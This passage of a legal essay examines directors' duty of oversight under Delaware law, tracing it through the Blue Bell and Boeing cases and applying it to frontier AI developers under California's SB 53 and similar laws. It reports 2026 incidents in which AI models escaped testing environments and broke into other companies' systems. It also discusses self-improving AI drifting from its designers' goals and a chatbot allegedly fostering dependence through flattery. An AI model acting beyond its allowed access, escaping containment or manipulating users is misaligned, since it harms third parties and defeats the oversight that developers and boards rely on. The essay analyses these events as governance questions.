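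A frontier developer would be an obvious place to apply this, since it could hardly argue that AI was unavailable or too expensive. Its directors could have a model read the full safety report and every staff comment on it, then list the disagreements missing from the slides. In the hypothetical case, that might have revealed the head of safety's request.

Helleringer and Möslein acknowledge limits to their proposal. Predictions are useful when past data make it possible to estimate the odds, but much less useful in new situations. There is little past data for estimating the chance that criminals will use an unprecedented model for a disastrous attack. Their argument is therefore stronger for interpreting the test results a company already has than for forecasting what will happen after a release. They also cite experiments in which people tended to accept AI advice wholesale, especially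 on heavily numerical questions.

Langenbucher is more concerned with boards that rely on AI too much. Directors may take advice, but they must "own" the decision by thinking about the advice and testing it. German courts have made this explicit. In one case, directors followed a lawyer's plan for raising capital that turned out to be illegal, and the court held that they should have checked for themselves whether the advice was plausible. Section 141(e) does not spell out such a check, but Langenbucher thinks it too assumes a human adviser whom directors can question. An AI system that cannot explain its prediction in terms of cause and effect does not fit that assumption. Langenbucher suggests that the duty of care should depend on how far a decision is a matter of business judgment and how much of it the board has handed to the AI.

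This matters for release decisions because developers already use models to assess models. Anthropic's August Risk Report, for example, includes a review by Claude. If an employee presents such a review to the board and vouches for it, section 141(e) probably covers the directors' reliance on the employee. The statute less clearly covers reliance on a model's conclusion that no person has checked. Current models will answer as many questions as a director asks, so Langenbucher's 2024 claim that directors cannot have a real conversation with an AI is out of date. But a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, and a director has no easy way to tell whether it does.

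Montagnani and Passador (2026) take a similar position in a study of directors' duties and the European Union's AI Act. They argue that courts should defer to boards only where AI tools support human judgment rather than replace it, because otherwise the business judgment rule would protect directors who had abdicated their responsibility.

As of December 2026, no court is known to have adopted a heightened duty of this kind. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes the AI judgment rule as an academic argument about where the law is heading, with no precedent or statute behind it. If Delaware did adopt the rule, a board that failed to use the tools would breach the duty of care, but an exculpation clause would still protect the directors from damages.

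## The duty of oversight: what the courts have required of boards

Many corporate disasters follow from things the board never decided. An employee skips an inspection or a manager fails to pass on a complaint, and the directors learn of the problem only after people are hurt. Stockholders who blame the board for such a disaster usually bring a *Caremark* claim, for breach of the duty of oversight. Many of these cases involve financial wrongdoing such as accounting fraud, but judges have also applied the duty in cases about contaminated food and unsafe aircraft.

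### Two kinds of failure

The duty dates from *Caremark*, a 1996 Chancery decision about a health care company. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up and monitor a system for overseeing significant legal risks. He called a claim for breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Chancery judges have often repeated the point since, "perhaps to redundance", as Zurn (2021) conceded in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

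The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they have "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so don't learn of problems that need their attention. To show that directors ignored their own system, a stockholder usually points to a red flag, a warning so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty.

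Directors are liable for either kind of failure only if they knew that they were not doing their job. Those who try to monitor the company but do it badly are not liable. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness, is not enough, as Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

Stockholders bring these claims anyway, partly because *Stone* classed a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty, which exculpation does not cover.

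Most of the leading cases are rulings on whether a suit could go forward. At that stage the judge assumes that the stockholder's specific factual allegations are true and asks, among other things, whether so many directors face a real prospect of liability that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. A claim that "survives" can proceed, but no court has yet found that the directors did what the complaint alleges. Companies usually settle before a court decides that question.

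In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe the duty of oversight. Boeing's executives had argued two years earlier that Delaware recognized no oversight claim against officers, and Vice Chancellor Zurn had left the question open.

### Mission-critical risk

For most of the doctrine's history, judges dismissed nearly every oversight claim at the first hearing. In June 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* showed that a claim could succeed at that stage. The case concerned Blue Bell, one of the largest US ice cream makers, which had a listeria outbreak in its plants in early 2015. The company recalled all its products, stopped production everywhere and laid off more than a third of its workers. Three people died, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

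The Supreme Court reinstated a stockholder's claim that the directors had made no good-faith effort to monitor food safety. It relied on six features of the complaint:

- The board had no committee that dealt with food safety.
- Management had no regular process for keeping the board informed about it.
- The board had no schedule for considering food safety risks, such as once a quarter.
- Management received worrying reports in the period before the deaths, but the minutes contain no sign that it passed them on.
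- Management gave the board some favorable information while leaving out important reports that painted a very different picture.
- The minutes contain no sign that the directors regularly discussed food safety.

Blue Bell's managers had complied with some food safety regulations, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for board oversight. Employees far below the board handle routine compliance, so it does not show that directors were monitoring anything.

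Food safety was Blue Bell's most central safety and legal issue. Such a "mission critical" risk is so central to the business that the board itself must make a good-faith effort to monitor it. Zurn read *Marchand* in 2021 to require directors to be more rigorous about such a risk when outside regulators govern it. The Supreme Court prescribed no particular committee or report and left directors "great discretion" to design a system that suits their industry. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that the facts were unusual and that the claim remains very hard to win. A board can avoid most of Blue Bell's failings by making one committee responsible for the risk and scheduling regular reviews.

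Later in 2019, in a case about the drug company Clovis Oncology, the Court of Chancery repeated that the duty "does not demand omniscience", even for mission-critical operations. It also distinguished overseeing the risks built into a company's business plan from overseeing compliance with positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations. Much of the later litigation depends on that distinction.

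### Business risk and legal risk

Delaware judges have been very reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor business risk, such as the risk of a bad loan or an unpopular product. The leading case is *Citigroup* (2009), in which stockholders sued over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. Chancellor William Chandler wrote that courts can almost never determine in hindsight whether directors weighed a risk properly. If stockholders could sue over such misjudgments by calling them failures of oversight, the business judgment rule would protect very little.

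The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to cybersecurity in 2022, after hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds. It held that directors make a business judgment when they decide how much effort to put into preventing crimes by outsiders, unless a statute or regulation imposes an obligation. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2023. The Chancery judge noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, but could imagine a court doing so in an extreme case of bad faith.

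Judges treat legal risk differently because directors have no discretion to break the law on purpose. In *Massey* (2011), stockholders of a coal company alleged that its chief executive dominated the board, knowingly flouted mine safety laws and put miners at risk to save money. The Court of Chancery found it reasonably conceivable that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith. Directors who knowingly cause a Delaware corporation to seek profit through illegal acts are disloyal to it, even if the savings exceed the fines.

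The line between business risk and legal compliance risk is less sharp than the Court of Chancery suggested in 2023, when it wrote that "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." A rule that requires a manufacturer to control quality, for example, leaves plenty of room for argument about how much control is enough. Judges have also described red flags in two slightly different ways. Some opinions require signs of obvious legal violations, while others also accept signs that the company was "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which could include a disaster that involved no lawbreaking. Zurn cited both descriptions in 2026 without choosing between them. The difference would matter a great deal to a company whose gravest risks are lightly regulated.

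The Court of Chancery took the narrower view in March 2026. B. Riley, a financial services company, had put $216.5 million into a buyout of Franchise Group, a retail business run by a friend of B. Riley's founder. Prosecutors then exposed a fraud at an unrelated investment firm, and the media linked the friend to it. B. Riley wrote off about $490 million on the investment. A stockholder alleged that the directors had missed several red flags, including falling financial projections and downgrades of Franchise Group's debt.

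In *Marchner v. Riley*, Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the suit. She reasoned that directors of a financial company weigh credit and valuation as part of their job, so bad news on those subjects was not a sign of illegality. The directors also had no duty to police another company, and it was not enough to allege that they "should have" known more. They had approved the investment after a meeting of just over an hour, allegedly using out-of-date projections. Will regarded this as essentially a complaint about negligent research, and B. Riley's charter protected the directors from damages for that.

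### Boeing's board before the 737 MAX crashes

The two Boeing decisions show how the duty works in practice better than any other pair of cases, because they involve the same company, judge and mission-critical risk.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, crashed and killed 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly forced the plane's nose down. Boeing estimated its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation. Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Zurn allowed their oversight claim to proceed.

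According to the complaint, none of the Boeing board's five standing committees was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk, mainly financial, and never took up the safety of the 737 MAX during its development. When the board approved the plane in 2011, no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design would make it less safe. Boeing's internal body for reviewing safety concerns had no channel to the directors. They never heard from the engineer at the 737 factory who wrote of being "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane".

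Boeing's lawyers pointed to slides that described safety as an "enduring value", to directors' visits to factories, and to updates on the plane's certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Zurn was not persuaded. The directors had followed the certification to track production and revenue, and a regulator's approval did not show that the board had its own monitoring system. The allegations closely matched those in *Marchand*.

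The claim that directors had ignored a red flag also survived. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened and assured them that the plane was safe. A newspaper then reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. The board's first call about the crash was optional, and nobody took minutes. In February 2019 the directors formally decided to put off any investigation, and the second plane crashed two weeks later.

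Zurn went further and found direct evidence that the directors knew they had fallen short. After the second crash, a director, Arthur Collins, proposed by email that the board devote a whole meeting to quality, and recalled that another company's board had begun every meeting with product safety. The lead director, David Calhoun, falsely told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Zurn gave Collins's emails too much weight, since a director can realize after a disaster what the board should have done before it. Calhoun's statements raise a similar problem. The complete absence of a system is the stronger ground for the ruling.

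Zurn dismissed one part of the case against the directors, a claim over their decision to let Muilenburg retire with unvested stock worth about $38.6 million instead of firing him for cause. The stockholders called this a payment for silence, but Zurn thought the directors could reasonably have wanted to spare Boeing further damage to its reputation. The court deferred to their deliberate choice about pay even though they may have failed badly at monitoring safety.

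The parties settled in November 2021. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to have an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, extensive safety reporting to the board, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and different people as chief executive and chair.

### Boeing's board before the door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, leaving a hole in the cabin. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the plug to repair defective rivets nearby, and nobody had put the bolts back, recorded their removal or inspected the work. The FAA then audited Boeing and alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, some by Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the plane's fuselage.

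Stockholders sued again. Zurn had by then joined the Delaware Supreme Court but returned to Chancery to decide the case, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represented Boeing. Zurn dismissed the suit on August 13, 2026.

The board had changed a great deal since 2019. Management reported on safety at every board meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with experience in fields such as engineering and aviation, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Some of those meetings followed the accident, one of them within a day. The committee received regular reports on safety risks, recent incidents, repairs to defective work and employees' concerns. The audit committee separately monitored compliance with FAA rules.

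| | Before the 737 MAX crashes | Before the door-plug accident |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for airplane safety | None | The Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | A subject at every meeting |
| Reports from management | Irregular, and almost always reassuring | Regular, including bad news |
| Employees' safety concerns | No route to the board | Regular updates on a confidential reporting program |
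| What stockholders alleged | No system, and an ignored red flag | Ignored red flags, and unsafe production targets |
| Result | Claim survived, then settled | Claim dismissed |

The stockholders could not plausibly say that this board had no system, so they argued that the system had produced dozens of red flags. They spent 95 pages of their complaint reciting reports that the directors had received over three years. Zurn objected that this would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty", and agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". This is a good argument, because directors would have a reason to ask for fewer candid reports if each one increased their chance of losing a lawsuit.

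Many of the reports concerned business risk. Management had told the board that the workforce was inexperienced after the pandemic, that Spirit's defective parts needed repair, and that crews were doing some jobs out of sequence. These conditions make mistakes more likely but are not in themselves illegal. Zurn thought reports of such general risks could show that the system was working.

A red flag must also resemble the harm that followed. The directors had read about debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts, poorly controlled tools and alleged retaliation against employees with safety duties. The stockholders did not allege that any of these had contributed to the accident, so Zurn held that they were not red flags for it. This requirement prevents stockholders from basing a claim on unrelated bad news in old board papers, but its effect depends on how broadly a judge describes the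 harm. Poorly controlled tools have little to do with missing bolts but a lot to do with a breakdown of quality control in the factory, and federal investigators linked the accident to "systemic nonconformance issues".

The stockholders also cited Boeing's failure to keep records when workers removed parts, which was relevant to the missing bolts. Annual compliance reports had told directors that the FAA had opened investigations and demanded corrective action. But the stockholders could not show that the directors knew what those investigations and demands were about, so Zurn found no red flag. This gives directors an awkward incentive to prefer vague reports, since a specific one would have protected Boeing's directors less. Trans Union's directors lost *Van Gorkom* partly because they failed to ask obvious questions, but that case concerned gross negligence.

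The stockholders' best evidence was about stamping, in which workers certify that they have completed a required step. Workers sometimes stamped steps incorrectly. Management classed this as a compliance problem within a high-priority category of risk. In 2023 it told the board that the problem had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that its remedies had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". Zurn still saw no red flag, because management had studied the causes, retrained workers and kept the directors informed. On this reasoning, directors can watch a safety problem persist for years without acting in bad faith, as long as management keeps seriously trying to fix it.

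Finally, the stockholders alleged that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They modeled this claim on *Massey* but did not allege that the targets broke the law or that Boeing's leaders were defying regulators. Zurn treated the number of planes to build each month as a business decision. The record also showed that management delayed production increases when problems arose. In April 2023, management listed supplier disruption and the pace of the increase as risks but concluded that they were manageable. Zurn would not infer bad faith just because a known risk had later caused a loss.

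### How much the 2026 ruling narrows the duty

Lawyers who advise companies disagree somewhat about how much has changed. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden think Zurn's analysis and tone mark a return to the older view that oversight claims should rarely survive. Wachtell Lipton (2026) presents the ruling as a reminder of existing principles. Both readings have some support, because Zurn relied almost entirely on earlier decisions but applied them to legal violations that had continued for years at a company with a terrible recent record.

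The Court of Chancery had been more receptive in 2025, in a case about Regions Bank that Yim and colleagues contrast with Boeing. Chancellor McCormick accepted a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag and allowed several lesser warnings to count together. The bank's directors did respond, but they took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they worked out how to replace the revenue. McCormick held that this delay could support an inference of bad faith.

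The cases can be reconciled. Boeing's directors were told of violations that management was trying to stop, whereas the Regions directors allegedly let violations continue because they were profitable. A stockholder challenging a slow response therefore needs evidence of why it was slow. An email comparing the cost of compliance with lost sales would help far more than additional routine reports.

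Courts continue to let other oversight claims proceed. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes one from September 2025. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery let stockholders pursue claims against directors and a chief executive over sexual misconduct at their company, a rare subject for an oversight suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) finds that since 2023 judges have dismissed many claims but allowed those that specifically allege a board failed to respond to clear warnings.

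### What directors gain from a working system

The duty of oversight gives directors a strong reason to build a reporting system and keep using it. Debevoise considers the 2026 opinion one of the most detailed accounts a Delaware court has given of adequate oversight, and advises boards to record each risk, the cause of each problem, the person responsible for it and the response. Boeing's directors had such records, which helped them more than they helped the stockholders, even though the stockholders' complaint quoted them at length.

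It is unclear how much of Boeing's improvement came from the threat of liability. The board set up the Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, about three months before the stockholders' first complaint. By then regulators had grounded the 737 MAX, and the company was losing billions of dollars. The settlement made the committee part of a binding agreement and added other requirements, so the lawsuit probably helped keep the reforms in place. The door-plug accident does not prove that the reforms failed, because nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without them.

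The duty places much weaker limits on what directors do with the information they receive. In the 2023 McDonald's case, the Court of Chancery held that the business judgment rule normally protects a decision about how to respond to a red flag. Directors may choose a remedy that fails, or keep an ambitious production target after hearing why it is risky. If they have a working reporting system, pay attention to it and do not knowingly break the law, they can accept a serious risk with little chance of being held liable on an oversight claim.

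## Applying the duty of oversight to frontier AI

Directors of a frontier developer would be most exposed to a *Caremark* claim if a court treated the risk of a model causing a catastrophe as mission-critical and a binding law required the company to control that risk. No Delaware court is known to have decided either point. The argument that the risk is mission-critical is fairly strong. The law changed in January 2026, when California began requiring the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

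### Is catastrophic model risk mission-critical?

Blue Bell depended on ice cream, so contaminated ice cream threatened the whole company. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly depend on their models. If someone used a model to carry out a devastating attack, its developer could face lawsuits, government restrictions and a loss of customers at the same time. OpenAI's directors would struggle to argue that this risk is peripheral, because the company wrote its Preparedness Framework to address harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people.

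The analogy with food and aircraft is weaker when a criminal misuses a model, as in many of the worst AI scenarios. Nobody intended Blue Bell's customers to fall ill or Boeing's planes to crash. In *SolarWinds*, the Court of Chancery treated protection against outsiders' crimes as a business decision. But a developer would be in a worse position than SolarWinds because it would have supplied the attacker's tool. The comparison with Boeing is closer if a model does something dangerous that nobody asked it to do.

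Food companies have accepted tests for listeria, while AI developers have no accepted test of whether a model is safe to release. The lack of such a test makes it harder to criticize how a board monitored the risk, but it doesn't excuse a board that never monitored it.

Alphabet and Meta could add that they earn most of their money from advertising. This argument may not help them much, because Boeing also builds military aircraft and Zurn still treated the safety of its airliners as mission-critical.

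Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* calls safety and controllability "a plausible candidate" for mission-critical treatment at companies whose core product depends on self-improving AI, but cautions that Delaware judges have not automatically extended that treatment to software. A court would probably extend it to OpenAI or Anthropic, but a stockholder would still have to show that the directors made no good-faith effort to monitor the risk. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, the kind of body that Blue Bell's board lacked. A claim that the board had no monitoring system is realistic only against a developer whose directors leave safety entirely to management.

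### What the law requires of developers

Blue Bell and Boeing also operated under detailed safety regulations. The table lists the nearest equivalents for AI. Its sources are the text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the final text of New York's RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the rules in the European Union's AI Act for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

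| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025, with enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The same | Evaluate models, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
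| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforced by | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |

The two American laws apply their main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer's framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, which safeguards those thresholds trigger, and how it reviews the thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Both laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

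New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law requiring independent third-party audits of developers' safety practices, which Dunne (2026) describes as a first in the United States.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the means to check them. The state sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The European rules are formally more demanding, because developers must reduce systemic risk whatever their own frameworks require. However, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) notes that developers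 make the disclosures required by the European rules to regulators and not to the public, so those rules may produce less evidence for stockholders. The best-known Delaware cases on lawbreaking concern American law, but the principle in *Massey* that directors may not pursue profit through illegal acts has no obvious exception for European law.

The federal government has tried to displace the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to promote a single national AI policy (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it found onerous. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes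 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that month, the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years. Congress had still not acted in September, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), and no federal statute is known to have displaced SB 53 since.

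Even if Congress did override SB 53, directors might still have legal duties, because the draft bill contains its own requirements for frontier developers. A Delaware judge would then ask whether the directors had ignored violations of those federal rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the requirements the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argues that the bill would be harmful overall because of its sweeping override of state law.

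### When a safety framework becomes law

Until 2026, no American statute required a developer to keep the promises in its safety framework. A developer that ignored its framework might have been liable for misleading customers or investors, but directors could depart from it for business reasons. A stockholder's objection would have concerned business risk rather than a violation of law.

SB 53 closes much of this gap by requiring large developers to write, publish and "comply with" a framework. Directors who know that their company is ignoring its framework now know that it is breaking California law. Oversight claims most often survive when they concern this kind of binding obligation. New York's law will have the same effect from January.

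California's fines are tiny for companies of this size, but under *Massey*, directors cannot treat a $1 million fine as part of the cost of a launch. Directors who did could owe the company damages for its resulting losses, and exculpation would not protect them. That liability under Delaware law could deter directors far more than California's penalty does.

Only California's attorney general can sue for that penalty, and New York's law expressly gives private parties no right to sue. A derivative suit should avoid both limits because the stockholder would be accusing the directors of disloyalty to the company, not seeking the state's penalty. Both statutes also leave remedies under other laws intact.

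A developer can still rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a materially changed version and a justification within 30 days of the change, but does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. A board could apparently weaken a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. A vague framework creates a similar problem, since a company that commits only to using its judgment can do almost anything without violating the framework.

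SB 53 may affect boards more through its less noticed whistleblower provision. Large developers must give employees who work on serious safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They withhold a report only from officers or directors accused of wrongdoing in it. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's engineers had no such route to the board. Directors who receive these reports will be better informed and find it harder to claim later that nobody warned them.

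### The 2026 incidents as red flags

In 2026, several boards learned that their companies' models had entered other organizations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. It concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

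The companies admit these events, but other claims are still allegations. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the Hugging Face intrusion. The nonprofits want a court to freeze the companies' models, according to AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). Three days later, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI. According to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court is known to have ruled on the merits of either suit.

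Some Delaware opinions require a red flag to point to lawbreaking, and it is unclear whether these incidents did. Hacking is a crime, but the main federal statute covers intentional intrusion, and the companies do not say they intended their models to break in. California's SB 53 did not settle the question either. The state said the Hugging Face incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) explains in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, though separate provisions cover large-scale catastrophes and some models that deceive their developers. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the incident.

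An incident that the company did not have to report can still reveal a violation. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover the risks of using models internally, so a director who learns of an intrusion has good reason to ask whether the company was following its framework at the time. A director who learned that it was not, and did nothing, would have ignored a sign of illegality.

The incidents would count as red flags only if they closely resembled the later harm. Suppose another model escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers. The resemblance would be close, and directors who had dismissed the earlier incidents would be vulnerable to an oversight claim. Now suppose that criminals use a released model to attack the hospital. The earlier incidents would have shown the directors what such models can do, but the company's failure then was in containing a test rather than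 in controlling customers' use of a model. A stockholder could describe both as failures to control a dangerous hacking ability. The 2026 Boeing ruling suggests that a judge would prefer the narrower description, as Zurn did when she found that poorly controlled tools were not a warning about missing bolts.

An incident at one company is weaker evidence against another company's directors, because Delaware judges look for warnings about the company the directors oversee. Meta's board might have been wise to ask questions after reading about Anthropic, but a warning about Meta itself would be stronger evidence against its directors.

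The board's response to the warning matters most. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding more unintended actions on real websites, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). OpenAI's pause in September also followed a containment problem. If directors knew of steps like these and kept checking that they worked, a court would be unlikely to infer bad faith from a later incident. It would be more suspicious of a board that received the same news and never discussed it.

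Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that AI leaves the *Caremark* standard unchanged but creates a new kind of red flag, a sign that the system meant to detect problems isn't working. Matera writes mainly about companies that use AI to monitor their own compliance, and gives the example of software whose alerts stay steady while regulators and whistleblowers find increasing wrongdoing. The idea applies equally well to AI developers. If OpenAI really did take days to notice the intrusion, that delay is a warning about its monitoring, regardless of how much damage the models did. Directors are not liable for a danger their system failed to detect, but they could be if they learn that the system misses dangers and do nothing about it.

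The attorney general's lawsuit may be a clearer red flag than the incidents. Zurn excused Boeing's directors partly because nobody could show that they knew what the FAA's investigations were about, whereas OpenAI's directors can read California's accusations against their company. *The Ungovernable Machine* discusses a case in which the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against directors of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, who had allegedly ignored warnings for years, including a Justice Department subpoena. OpenAI's directors do not have to agree with California, but they would be wise to investigate its accusations and record what they find.

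### Self-improving systems

The Ungovernable Machine applies *Caremark* to self-improving AI. The post uses the term for systems that make lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce their intelligence, where each change makes further changes easier and people approve few of the steps. It warns that small errors can build up over many rounds, that a system's behavior can drift from what its designers wanted, and that a manipulated instruction can gradually replace the system's original goal.

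The post rejects the usual defense that such a system is too complex for a board to follow, because the company chooses whether to keep permanent logs, whether a person must approve each change, and whether a model can put its own code into use. If the company leaves these controls out because they are slow or expensive, it has deliberately made the system impossible to monitor. The post argues that this makes bad faith easier to prove, because the failure to monitor was not accidental.

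This is a useful answer to the complexity defense, but it does not show that the directors knew about the choice. An engineer may turn off a log to save money without telling the board. Even if the directors approved, weighing the cost of a control against its benefit is usually a business judgment. The post acknowledges much of this difficulty and concludes that a stockholder would need evidence that someone told the directors that particular design decisions would make the system impossible to monitor, and that the directors went ahead without adequate controls.

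The post advises a company's chief lawyer to present AI self-improvement to the board as a matter of safety and legal compliance, so that it isn't treated as a business risk. This is sound advice for a board that wants to take the risk seriously. But presenting it this way doesn't create a legal duty, and a judge would want to know which law the company had broken.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The post argues that this rule covers experiments with self-improvement, even if the company never releases the model. But it treats a missed report as only one fact among many in a *Caremark* case. In the post's view, a board that ignored its lawyer's explanation of the rule could be found to have acted in bad faith, whereas never having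 heard of the rule would show only poor governance. This is probably right under Delaware law, but it gives executives a reason to tell directors less.

### From tort verdicts to a duty to monitor

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) uses tort law, rather than a safety statute, to apply the duty of oversight. Injured people can sue a company for negligence, and if a jury decides that a product feature is unreasonably dangerous, the board cannot dismiss the resulting liability as ordinary business risk. Consumer safety then becomes mission-critical, and under *Marchand* the board must monitor it. Gadinis compares such a verdict to the 2023 federal cybersecurity disclosure rules, which gave boards a firmer legal reason to monitor hacking.

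In the main example, *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a Los Angeles jury on March 25, 2026 found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that had harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. Federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff avoided that protection by suing over the design of the products, including endless scrolling and videos that play automatically. In internal documents, employees described addiction as a goal.

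*Raine v. OpenAI* applies the same theory to a chatbot. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued in August 2025. According to Gadinis, they allege that GPT-4o encouraged psychological dependence through features such as its memory, flattery and humanlike manner. They also allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor. These allegations have not led to a verdict, as those in *K.G.M.* did.

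The first step in Gadinis's argument is the weakest. Almost every manufacturer faces injury claims, and a Delaware judge could regard them as a predictable cost of doing business. A jury can find a design negligent even if no director knew it was dangerous. Federal disclosure rules are also an imperfect comparison, because they apply to every listed company in advance, while a verdict decides one dispute after the harm and may be overturned on appeal. But directors who know about a verdict and keep the same feature without investigating it would struggle to justify that decision. A verdict therefore works better as a red flag about a particular design than as proof that all product safety is mission-critical.

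Gadinis compares the allegation that OpenAI overrode a request from its safety team to *Marchand*. The comparison holds only if the directors had no way of hearing such requests, or heard this one and ignored it. Gadinis also connects the claims against OpenAI's officers to the officers' duty of oversight that the Court of Chancery recognized in the McDonald's case. Officers owe that duty to the corporation, so the family could not enforce it directly, though a stockholder might later use evidence from the family's case.

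Both lawsuits concern harm to a product's own users. Capability thresholds are mostly meant to prevent attacks on other people, and *K.G.M.* has little bearing on whether a developer is responsible for those attacks. The argument gives boards a good reason to monitor how chatbots treat vulnerable users, but a weaker one to monitor cyberattacks.

### The invented release decision

Suppose SB 53 covers the developer in the hypothetical, and criminals use its new model to attack a chain of hospitals. The company pays hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements, and a stockholder sues the directors for breaching their duty of oversight.

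| Claim | If the board never heard the objection | If the board overruled the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The board had no system for monitoring safety | Possible, if the 40-minute call was all the board ever did | Weaker, because the concern reached the board |
| The board ignored a red flag | Weak: the directors did not know of the request | Weak: they considered it and took advice |
| The board knowingly broke the law | Weak: the model scored below the published threshold | Weak, for the same reason |
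| The chief executive hid a warning | The strongest claim | None |

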